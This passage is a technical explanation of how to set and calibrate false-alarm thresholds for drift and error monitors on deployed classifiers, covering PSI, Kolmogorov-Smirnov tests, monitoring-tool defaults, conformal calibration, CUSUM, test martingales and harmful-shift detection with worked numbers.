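| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 inputs and ten bins, almost a quarter of unchanged populations would trigger a rebuild. Potgieter and colleagues also consider the low detection rate at 500 inputs a fault. That is less clear, because a true value of 0.1 is well below the cut-off of 0.25, and a precise measurement should be too. Missing a shift of that size is a fault only if the shift harms the model.

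Their replacement makes the tolerable change explicit. It uses Pearson's chi-square measure,

$$\text{PRS} = \sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{(\hat{p}_j-p_j)^2}{p_j}$$

and the user states how far any bin's share may move, for example by 2 percentage points. The threshold then depends on that tolerance, the number of bins and the number of inputs. With ten equal bins and 10,000 inputs, an ordinary test for any change at all raises an alarm at a PRS of 0.0017. If half the bins may gain 2 points and the other half lose 2, the threshold rises to about 0.048. The idea is the same as putting a threshold between harmless and harmful shifts, except that the tolerance is for a change in the inputs. Engineers still have to check what a 2-point change does to accuracy.

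Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested the PSI with a cut-off of 0.2 on a census table of 14 columns. Each simulated month had 30 daily batches with no shift. These are the average numbers of days with a false alarm:

| Rows per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0.0 |

Singh concludes that the PSI needs more than about 200 rows, but this figure applies to this table, with ten bins per column and a cut-off of 0.2. At 100 rows, alarms are more frequent than the chi-square formula predicts for 14 columns with ten equal bins, possibly because rare values leave some bins nearly empty.

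In the same study, Singh favours the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which detected up to 90% of days with a shift and raised few false alarms at every batch size. However, a test at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 1.5 of 30 clean days, and Singh reports only 0 to 0.4. The figures are also identical with and without a correction for testing several columns. The corrected level of 0.007 would produce an average of about 0.2 days, so both sets of results probably include the correction.

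### Defaults in monitoring tools

Fixed cut-offs remain common in current software. Alibaba Cloud's *Population stability index (PSI)*, updated in March 2026, treats values below 0.1 as insignificant. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* considers 0.1 a moderate difference and 0.2 a severe one, though it suggests adjusting the thresholds to the model's performance. Minitab also states that the PSI tends to increase with sample size, but in an unchanged population it tends to decrease. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* advises against using the same cut-off everywhere for a closely related measure and recommends choosing one for each use.

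Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift* lists default thresholds for more than a dozen measures. For numeric columns, the tool uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a p-value threshold of 0.05 if the reference set has at most 1,000 rows. For larger reference sets, it uses a normalized Wasserstein distance with a threshold of 0.1. Because this choice depends on the size of the reference set, the 0.1 threshold can apply even when the window is small.

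A distance threshold of 0.1 standard deviations can cause constant alarms even when the data has not changed. For normally distributed values, a window of $n$ inputs from the same distribution as a very large reference set lies on average about $1.29/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from that set. With 120 inputs, the average distance is 0.12, which is above the threshold. It falls below 0.1 only with about 170 inputs or more.

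The tool also has a rule for the whole table, which by default requires half of the columns to drift. A broken sensor that affects 1 column out of 20 does not trigger that rule. The drift tests also do not detect an increase in empty values, so Evidently AI recommends a separate test for those.

Defaults for the same measure can differ widely between tools. Evidently's threshold for the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 0.1, while WhyLabs uses 0.7 in a monitor for categorical columns. For a normal distribution, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of 0.28 standard deviations, and 0.7 to a shift of 2.3. The WhyLabs example also compares new data with the previous seven days. Dirt that builds up on a lens over months would become part of that baseline, so the monitor might never detect it.

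Other tools derive the threshold from clean data. DataEval measures the Wasserstein distance between training and validation data for each feature and uses it as a baseline. This helps if the validation set is about as large as the windows. Otherwise, the baseline has the wrong amount of chance variation.

NannyML comes closer to the clean-window method. According to NannyML's *Thresholds*, the tool computes a measure for each window, or "chunk", of the reference data and by default allows three standard deviations on either side of the average. NannyML's *Chunking* says the default window is a tenth of whatever data the user supplies. If the reference set has 10,000 rows and the new data 80,000, the tool compares windows of 8,000 rows with thresholds from windows of 1,000. If the measure is an average, the threshold is then equivalent to 8.5 standard deviations for the larger windows instead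 of three, and the monitor misses shifts it could have caught. If the two dataset sizes were swapped, it would flag about 29% of harmless windows. Users can avoid both problems by setting a fixed number of rows per window.

Ten reference windows are also very few. NannyML's *Chunking Considerations* calls six a reasonable minimum, though far from optimal. If the values follow a normal distribution, limits at three standard deviations should flag 0.27% of harmless windows. But when the tool estimates the mean and standard deviation from ten windows, it flags about 2.4% on average, and with six it flags about 5%. An engineer with 10,000 clean rows and a window of 120 rows could cut 83 non-overlapping windows instead, which would bring the rate much closer to 0.27%.

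## Keeping false alarms to a stated rate in long use

A monitor that rarely raises a false alarm in a single check can still raise many in a day. If it checks four-second windows with a 5% false-alarm rate, it raises about 45 false alarms an hour, and the first will probably come within a minute. A monitor that checks single frames at 30 a second with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 18 a minute.

### From an alarm budget to a threshold

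Engineers can avoid this by starting from an alarm budget, the number of false alarms the system can tolerate in a given time. Dividing the budget by the number of checks in that time gives the false-alarm rate that each check may have. For a budget of one false alarm in 10 hours, the rates are:

| Monitor | Checks per hour | Allowed rate per check |
|---|---|---|
| One reading every ten seconds | 360 | 1 in 3,600 |
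| Four-second windows | 900 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Single frames, 30 a second | 108,000 | 1 in 1,080,000 |

The allowed false-alarm rate determines the threshold. For a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance on windows of 120 independent frames, a rate of 1 in 9,000 requires a threshold of about 0.20, more than twice the starting value of 0.087 that Farhad and colleagues used. If the scores follow a bell curve, lowering the rate from 5% to 1 in 9,000 raises the threshold from 1.64 to 3.69 standard deviations. If bad cases are centred on 2, as in the earlier examples, this reduces recall in a single check from 64% to 5%.

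Some systems can tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate. If a hospital's monitor checks 200 patient records a day and the staff can look into two false alarms a day, each check can have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The false-alarm budget should count separate alarms, because neighbouring frames look alike and false alarms come in bursts. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), whose detector monitors the current that AI chips draw, reports how many alarms start per hour and what share of the time an alarm is active. The detector starts an alarm only when it flags 3 of 5 consecutive windows, and ends it after 5 unflagged windows in a row. If windows were independent and the detector flagged 5% of the clean ones, this rule would cut 45 false alarms an hour to about one every two hours. A shift strong enough to push every window over the threshold would still raise the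 alarm after three windows. The rule helps less when neighbouring windows are correlated, because one unusual stretch of road, for example, can push several of them over the threshold.

### Conformal thresholds

Suppose engineers have the scores of 999 clean inputs that trained neither the classifier nor the monitor, and they want a false-alarm rate of 1%. Conformal calibration puts the threshold at the 990th smallest score. With $n$ scores and a target rate $\alpha$, the general rule is to take the $k$-th smallest, where

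$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

A new clean input then has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The earlier 95% rule uses the same idea but omits the small correction for a finite sample. If the monitor is meant to catch the classifier's errors, the 999 scores must come from inputs it classified correctly.

The guarantee assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 999 old scores and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. When all 1,000 scores are ranked together, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. It exceeds the 990th smallest old score only if it ranks among the 10 highest, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower this probability.

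The same ranking gives a p-value for each input:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If 4 of the 999 clean scores are at least as high as the new score, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. This is below 0.01, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 scores that the engineers might have collected. The one set they have may give a higher or lower false-alarm rate in use. If the scores are continuous, that rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990, which has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 9,999 scores, the standard deviation would fall to 0.1 percentage points. Engineers who need more certainty can use a higher threshold. The 995th smallest of 999 scores keeps the rate at or below 1% with a probability of 97%, but it lowers the average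 rate to 0.5%, so the monitor misses more of the inputs it should flag.

Very low false-alarm rates require a lot of clean data. With 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 9,000 requires at least 8,999 clean windows, or ten hours of data at four seconds per window. With that minimum, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set. Even so, one such set in 20 would give at least three times the intended rate.

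The guarantee doesn't limit how many errors the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned random scores would satisfy it and catch 1% of the errors. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each condition. If 90% of the inputs come from daylight and 10% from dusk, false-alarm rates of 0.5% in daylight and 5.5% at dusk average out to 1%. Finally, the guarantee fails once the clean data drift. If the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve and rise by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate goes from 1% to 3.4%.

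### Fitting a curve to the clean scores

SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor for self-driving software, sets its threshold in a different way. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* assumes that the rebuilding error of each pixel roughly follows a bell curve. The mean of the squared errors then approximately follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers. The researchers fit this curve to the rebuilding errors of the training images and put the threshold at

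$$\tau = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

where $F$ is the fitted cumulative distribution and $\epsilon$ is the false-alarm rate they will accept. In their example the curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392. That gives an average error of 0.038 and a threshold of 0.056 for a 5% rate, 0.065 for 1% and 0.086 for 1 in 10,000.

A fitted curve can thus give a threshold for false-alarm rates far too low to measure directly from the clean data. At those rates, though, the threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail, where there are few or no data to check it. The experiments compared the intended rates with those measured in a simulator under the same conditions as in training. The researchers used the same method to set the threshold for DeepRoad, an older monitor that measures how far an image lies from the training images.

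| Source of the score | Intended rate 5% | Intended rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 2.2% | 0% |
| Network that predicts the next frame | 0% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The researchers take this to confirm that the gamma curve fits. It mostly does when the intended false-alarm rate is 5%, but when the intended rate is 1%, the measured rates range from 0% to 4%. The researchers also fitted the curve to scores from single images, but in use they smoothed the score over several frames and counted false alarms in windows of about three seconds, so a close match may be partly luck. A conformal threshold computed from smoothed scores on separate drives would avoid both the assumed curve and the mismatch between fitting and use.

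Even the good results would exceed a strict limit on false alarms. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a rate of 4.6% means about 55 false alarms an hour, and 0.2% means two or three. When the simulator added rain, snow, fog or darkness, the variational autoencoder's false-alarm rate rose to 12% at the first setting and 5% at the second, because many of the altered scenes did not cause the car to misbehave. It detected 77% of upcoming misbehaviours at the first setting and 56% at the second. When the threshold was set for even lower false-alarm rates, it detected almost none.

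### CUSUM: adding up weak evidence

A monitor that checks each window separately against a very strict threshold does not use evidence that builds up across windows. Ten slightly suspicious windows in a row are stronger evidence of a problem than one, but this monitor accepts all ten.

Repeating an ordinary test on all the data so far doesn't keep false alarms to the stated rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 sequences and recomputed a standard confidence bound as the data arrived. The bound had a permitted error rate of 10% at any one time, but it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences. Engineers could divide the permitted rate among the checks, for example by giving check $i$ a share proportional to $1/i^2$. With 5% in total, the hundredth check would then get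 0.0003%, which makes later shifts hard to detect.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a better way to combine checks. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. It starts at zero and adds each score's excess over the usual average $\mu_0$, minus an allowance $K$:

$$U_t = \max(0,\; U_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - K)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $U_t$ exceeds a limit $H$. While nothing is wrong, the allowance $K$ pulls the sum back towards zero, and the maximum keeps it from going below zero. After a shift larger than $K$, the sum tends to climb. Engineers usually set $K$ to half the shift they want to detect quickly.

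The limit $H$ trades delay against the time between false alarms. For independent four-second windows whose scores follow a bell curve, with $K$ at half a standard deviation, a standard approximation gives these averages for a shift of one standard deviation:

| Limit $H$, in standard deviations | Time to a false alarm | Time to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 minutes | 33 seconds |
| 5 | 1 hour | 41 seconds |
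| 8 | 21 hours | 65 seconds |
| 10 | 157 hours | 81 seconds |

Raising the limit increases the time to a false alarm exponentially but the detection delay only linearly. A threshold on single windows that also gave one false alarm in 21 hours would take 34 minutes on average to detect the same shift, instead of 65 seconds.

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, formalize this trade-off. They monitor software that predicts the paths of nearby cars and look for the rule with the shortest worst-case detection delay among those whose average time to a false alarm is at least a stated value.

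The time to a false alarm can vary widely around its average. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) applies CUSUM to a classifier's stated probabilities. When each true label arrives, the method compares how well it fits the stated probabilities with how well it fits probabilities that differ from them by a specified amount. It recomputes the alarm limit at every step to keep the chance of a false alarm constant. In simulations with that chance set at 1 in 200, the average time to a false alarm was between 205 and 234 steps, but a tenth of the false alarms came within about 26 to 41 steps. When the probabilities were wrong, with the odds doubled or halved or the spread too wide or too narrow, the alarm came after 14 to 43 steps on average.

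They also trained a network to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. Its raw confidence was badly calibrated, and the CUSUM rose quickly. After they used 2,500 images to correct the confidence, the CUSUM stayed within its limits for the remaining 7,500. Those limits allowed a false alarm with probability 0.00001 per step, so even a perfectly calibrated network would have had a 7% chance of an alarm over those 7,500 images.

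### Test martingales: limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Test martingales can limit the chance that one ever occurs, however often the monitor checks.

They are easiest to explain as a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that everything is normal. Each new observation multiplies the wealth by a factor $E_t \ge 0$. The monitor must choose the bet before it sees the observation, and under the hypothesis the factor's expected value, given everything seen so far, must not exceed 1. The wealth after $t$ steps is

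$$M_t = E_1 \times E_2 \times \dots \times E_t$$

Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever gets large:

$$P\big(\text{some } M_t \ge 1/\alpha\big) \le \alpha$$

To see why, suppose a gambler in such a game could reach 20 with a probability above 5% and stopped there. The expected wealth would then exceed 1, which a fair or unfavourable game doesn't allow. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The same alarm level works for an e-process, a slightly more general kind of wealth whose expected value is at most 1 under any stopping rule.

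For example, suppose a monitor flags at most 10% of clean inputs, and a second test should detect when it starts flagging more. The second test multiplies its wealth by 3 after each flagged input and by 7/9 after each unflagged one. If 10% of inputs are flagged, the expected factor is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 7/9 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If fewer are flagged, the test's wealth shrinks on average.

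| Input | Flagged? | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 7/9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Yes | 3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | No | 7/9 | 1.81 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | 5.44 |
| 5 | Yes | 3 | 16.33 |
| 6 | Yes | 3 | 49.00 |

The wealth passes 20 at the sixth input, and the test raises an alarm.

These factors suit an increase from 10% to 30%, because 3 is 30% divided by 10% and 7/9 is 70% divided by 90%. At a rate of 30%, the test needs about 20 inputs on average. At 15%, the wealth tends to shrink, and the test will usually miss the change. Recent monitors therefore adjust their bets as they run or combine many different bets. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, check whether the safety certificate of a learned controller still holds, choosing the size of each bet from earlier observations in the same run. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026),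 in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, test whether a model of an agent's surroundings is still accurate by averaging the wealth of many different bets. In experiments with 925 monitoring problems, this detected mismatches sooner than earlier monitors did. Neither paper deals with image or tabular classifiers, but the same betting rules can be used to monitor them.

A long quiet period also delays detection. After 100 clean inputs of which 10 were flagged, the wealth in the example is about 0.00001, and the test then takes about 95 inputs at the 30% rate to raise an alarm, rather than 20 inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy of starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests reaches its limit. For a fixed bet, this is the same as running a CUSUM on the logarithms of the factors.

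The guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur, rather than the chance of ever raising one. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 steps, which is far too short. Guaranteeing an average of at least 9,000 steps requires raising the alarm level from 20 to 9,000. In the example, this only triples the number of inputs needed, from about 20 to about 59.

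Engineers also have to count how many tests they run. If each car starts a new test on every drive and the false alarm limit is 5% per drive, a fleet that makes 1,000 drives a day can expect up to 50 false alarms a day.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A test can keep to its stated false-alarm rate and still waste people's time, because it may correctly detect a harmless shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas show this with conformal test martingales, which grow when the p-values of new inputs are too small. In their simulations, the martingales behaved much the same under a slow drift that hardly affected accuracy and under one that reduced it substantially. They also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first input, because all the inputs then came from the same shifted distribution.

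Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the error rate itself. This requires true labels for at least some inputs, though the labels may arrive late.

1. From labelled held-out data, compute an upper bound $U$ on the classifier's normal error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the increase in error that still counts as harmless.
3. As labels arrive, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since the start of use. This bound has to hold at all steps at once, which the betting method makes possible.
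4. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In one simulation with 1,000 held-out cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. A classifier with a measured error rate of 6% and a tolerance of 5 points would then trigger an alarm once the lower bound exceeded about 13.5% (6 + 2.5 + 5).

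Two tests of the method used altered images. The first used a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with altered digits in batches of 50 and a tolerance of 10 points. Over 50 runs, only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though to a person it looks like the mildest change. The second test used CIFAR-10 photographs with three strengths of fog, and a classifier that gives a set of possible labels instead of one. The error was the share of sets without the correct label, and the tolerance was 5 points. Only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful.

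The average error rate since the start reacts slowly after a long good period. If a classifier handles 10,000 inputs normally and its error rate then jumps by 20 points, the average needs another 3,333 inputs to rise by 5 points, even before any allowance for uncertainty. Change-detection methods can instead start accumulating evidence afresh. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes one for harmful shifts, with a shorter expected delay for larger rises in error.

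A second model can reduce the number of true labels needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* gives unlabelled inputs artificial labels from another network and uses the few true labels to correct the resulting bias. In its simplest form, the estimate of the error rate is

$$\text{error on artificial labels} + \text{average of (true error} - \text{artificial error) on labelled inputs}$$

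The researchers monitored a small CIFAR-10 network while they gradually added noise to the images. At each step they had one image with its true label and 15 images labelled by a much larger network. The true error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. The larger network's labels therefore brought the alarm forward by only about 40 steps. The permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is high for a safety monitor.

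### Estimating harm without labels

Many systems don't get labels in time to use them. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the classifier's error on each input. The estimates only need to roughly separate high-error inputs from low-error ones. Using labelled data, they choose a threshold so that at most 20% of the inputs above it actually have low error. In use, they track the share of inputs above the threshold using a bound that holds at every step.

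A test on tabular data used US census records. A random forest for each state, trained on records from 2014, predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each forest was then applied to the other states over five years, with the new data introduced at step 3,300. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The average alarm came at step 3,727. A simpler version, which tracked the average estimated error, detected 1% of the harmful shifts, and 19% of its alarms were false.

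The method did better on four other tables with artificial shifts, made by leaving most examples of some group out of the training data and then bringing them back. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. In a test on photographs of faces, the shift came from adding more blond men, a group on which the network did badly. The second model explained only about a third of the variation in the error, but the method still followed the true errors closely.

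The guarantee on false alarms assumes that inputs that look difficult but have a low error do not become more common, and nobody can check this without labels. Fog that leaves signs readable could break this assumption. In the experiments on tabular data, the share of low-error inputs above the cut mostly stayed below 25% after the shift but sometimes reached 40%.

Another approach estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence. If a classifier gets 10% of clean inputs wrong, a method called ATC finds the confidence value that 10% of clean inputs fall below. If 25% of new inputs later fall below that value, ATC estimates an accuracy of 75%. The estimate fails when the classifier becomes confidently wrong, and it can fail even without any shift. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of classifiers that screen for harmful content, set each monitor's threshold by replaying streams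 without drift, allowing a false alarm on 30% of them. On 90 new streams without drift, ATC raised an alarm every time, while a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's scores raised none. Although that test measures accuracy less directly, it was the more useful alarm, since it also detected all 100 streams with attacks.

Some harmful changes leave almost no trace in the inputs. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated change to a table with 22 input columns lowered a classifier's precision from 0.78 to below 0.70. Neither Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three most important columns nor a check on how well the rows could be rebuilt from a few combined columns detected the change. A third monitor raised scattered alarms both before and after the change, because the largest of 22 distances often exceeds a fixed threshold by chance. A detector with immediate access to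 the true labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began. Without labels, the absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence that accuracy has held up.

### Correlated inputs

Most of these guarantees assume that clean inputs are independent or at least exchangeable, but video frames usually satisfy neither condition. In the betting example, suppose flags on clean frames come in runs, so that a flagged frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The expected factor after a flag is then 1.89 instead of 1, and the wealth can pass 20 when nothing is wrong. Conformal calibration also becomes less reliable, because 999 correlated frames provide as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

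Guo and Su found that prediction errors in three real driving datasets switched between a low mode for routine traffic and a high mode for difficult situations. When cars followed one another on a highway, the chance of switching at each step was about 0.15, so a mode lasted almost seven steps on average. An ordinary CUSUM could flag a normal difficult stretch as a lasting change. Their monitor therefore uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare blocks of consecutive error pairs with normal driving, and adds up the distances in a CUSUM. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for the best older method.

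A simpler remedy is to use fewer inputs, such as one frame from each stretch of road, and accept a longer delay. Engineers can also replay long, unbroken clean recordings through the finished monitor, count the separate alarms, and raise the limit until the false alarm rate is no higher than the stated rate. If the stated rate is one false alarm in 10 hours, they need far more than 10 hours of recordings, because even if the true rate were three times that, 10 hours would still pass without an alarm 5% of the time.

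### When to recalibrate

Engineers need to recalibrate the monitor whenever they retrain the classifier, replace a camera or change how the software prepares the inputs, because the old clean scores no longer describe the system. They should also recalibrate when the number of confirmed false alarms clearly differs from the budget. With a budget of two a day, a monitor should raise about 60 false alarms in 30 days, give or take 8, so a count of 90 would almost never happen by chance.

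More alarms than expected may also mean that the monitor is right, so someone has to check whether the alarms were false before recalibrating. Franck and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone has changed the model, whether the season, weather or time of day differs from training, and whether new kinds of object have appeared.

Recalibrating on recent data without these checks can hide a shift. Suppose dirt on a lens raises the scores by 0.1 standard deviations a week, and the software resets the 1% threshold every week from the latest images. The false-alarm rate is at most 1.3% in any week, so nothing seems wrong. But after 20 weeks the scores have risen by two standard deviations, and the original threshold would flag 37% of the images. Some drift detectors update their baseline in this way by design. Franck and colleagues note that the version of CUSUM usually used in drift detection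 calculates its normal average from all the observations so far, including the newest. Podkopaev and Ramdas found a similar weakness in conformal test martingales, whose evidence of a shift can start to shrink once the shifted data have become the "new normal".

A classifier that keeps learning can also correct its errors before a monitor detects the shift that caused them. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) used a CUSUM to monitor the errors of a random forest that updates itself with every new label. At one setting, the monitor detected 92% of shifts that raised the error rate by 33 points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points, because the forest adapted to the larger shift so quickly that the errors stopped before the sum reached its limit. On a real stream of insect-sensor data, the monitor instead raised 86 alarms for one true change, because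 the forest kept replacing its trees and each untrained replacement made new errors. With a single tree that didn't replace itself, the monitor raised 7 alarms.

On simulated financial data, the CUSUM-type monitor detected none of 1,080 shifts when paired with the adaptive forest, and 913 of them when paired with a forest that had no built-in way to replace trees. The second forest adapted less well, and in another test its accuracy after a severe shift was about 24 points lower than the adaptive forest's. A monitor that compared windows of errors detected nearly all the shifts with the adaptive forest, so that kind of monitor is the better choice for engineers who want a classifier that keeps learning. They could also run a frozen copy of the classifier beside it and monitor the copy's errors.

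Engineers should also keep the original reference set unchanged and compare every proposed calibration set with both it and the previous calibration set, so that small weekly changes can't add up unnoticed. If the new set differs, they should label a random sample of it before adopting it. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, 500 labels give a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If accuracy has not fallen, the new threshold is reasonable. If it has fallen, the alarms were justified, and engineers should clean the lens or retrain the classifier before changing the threshold.
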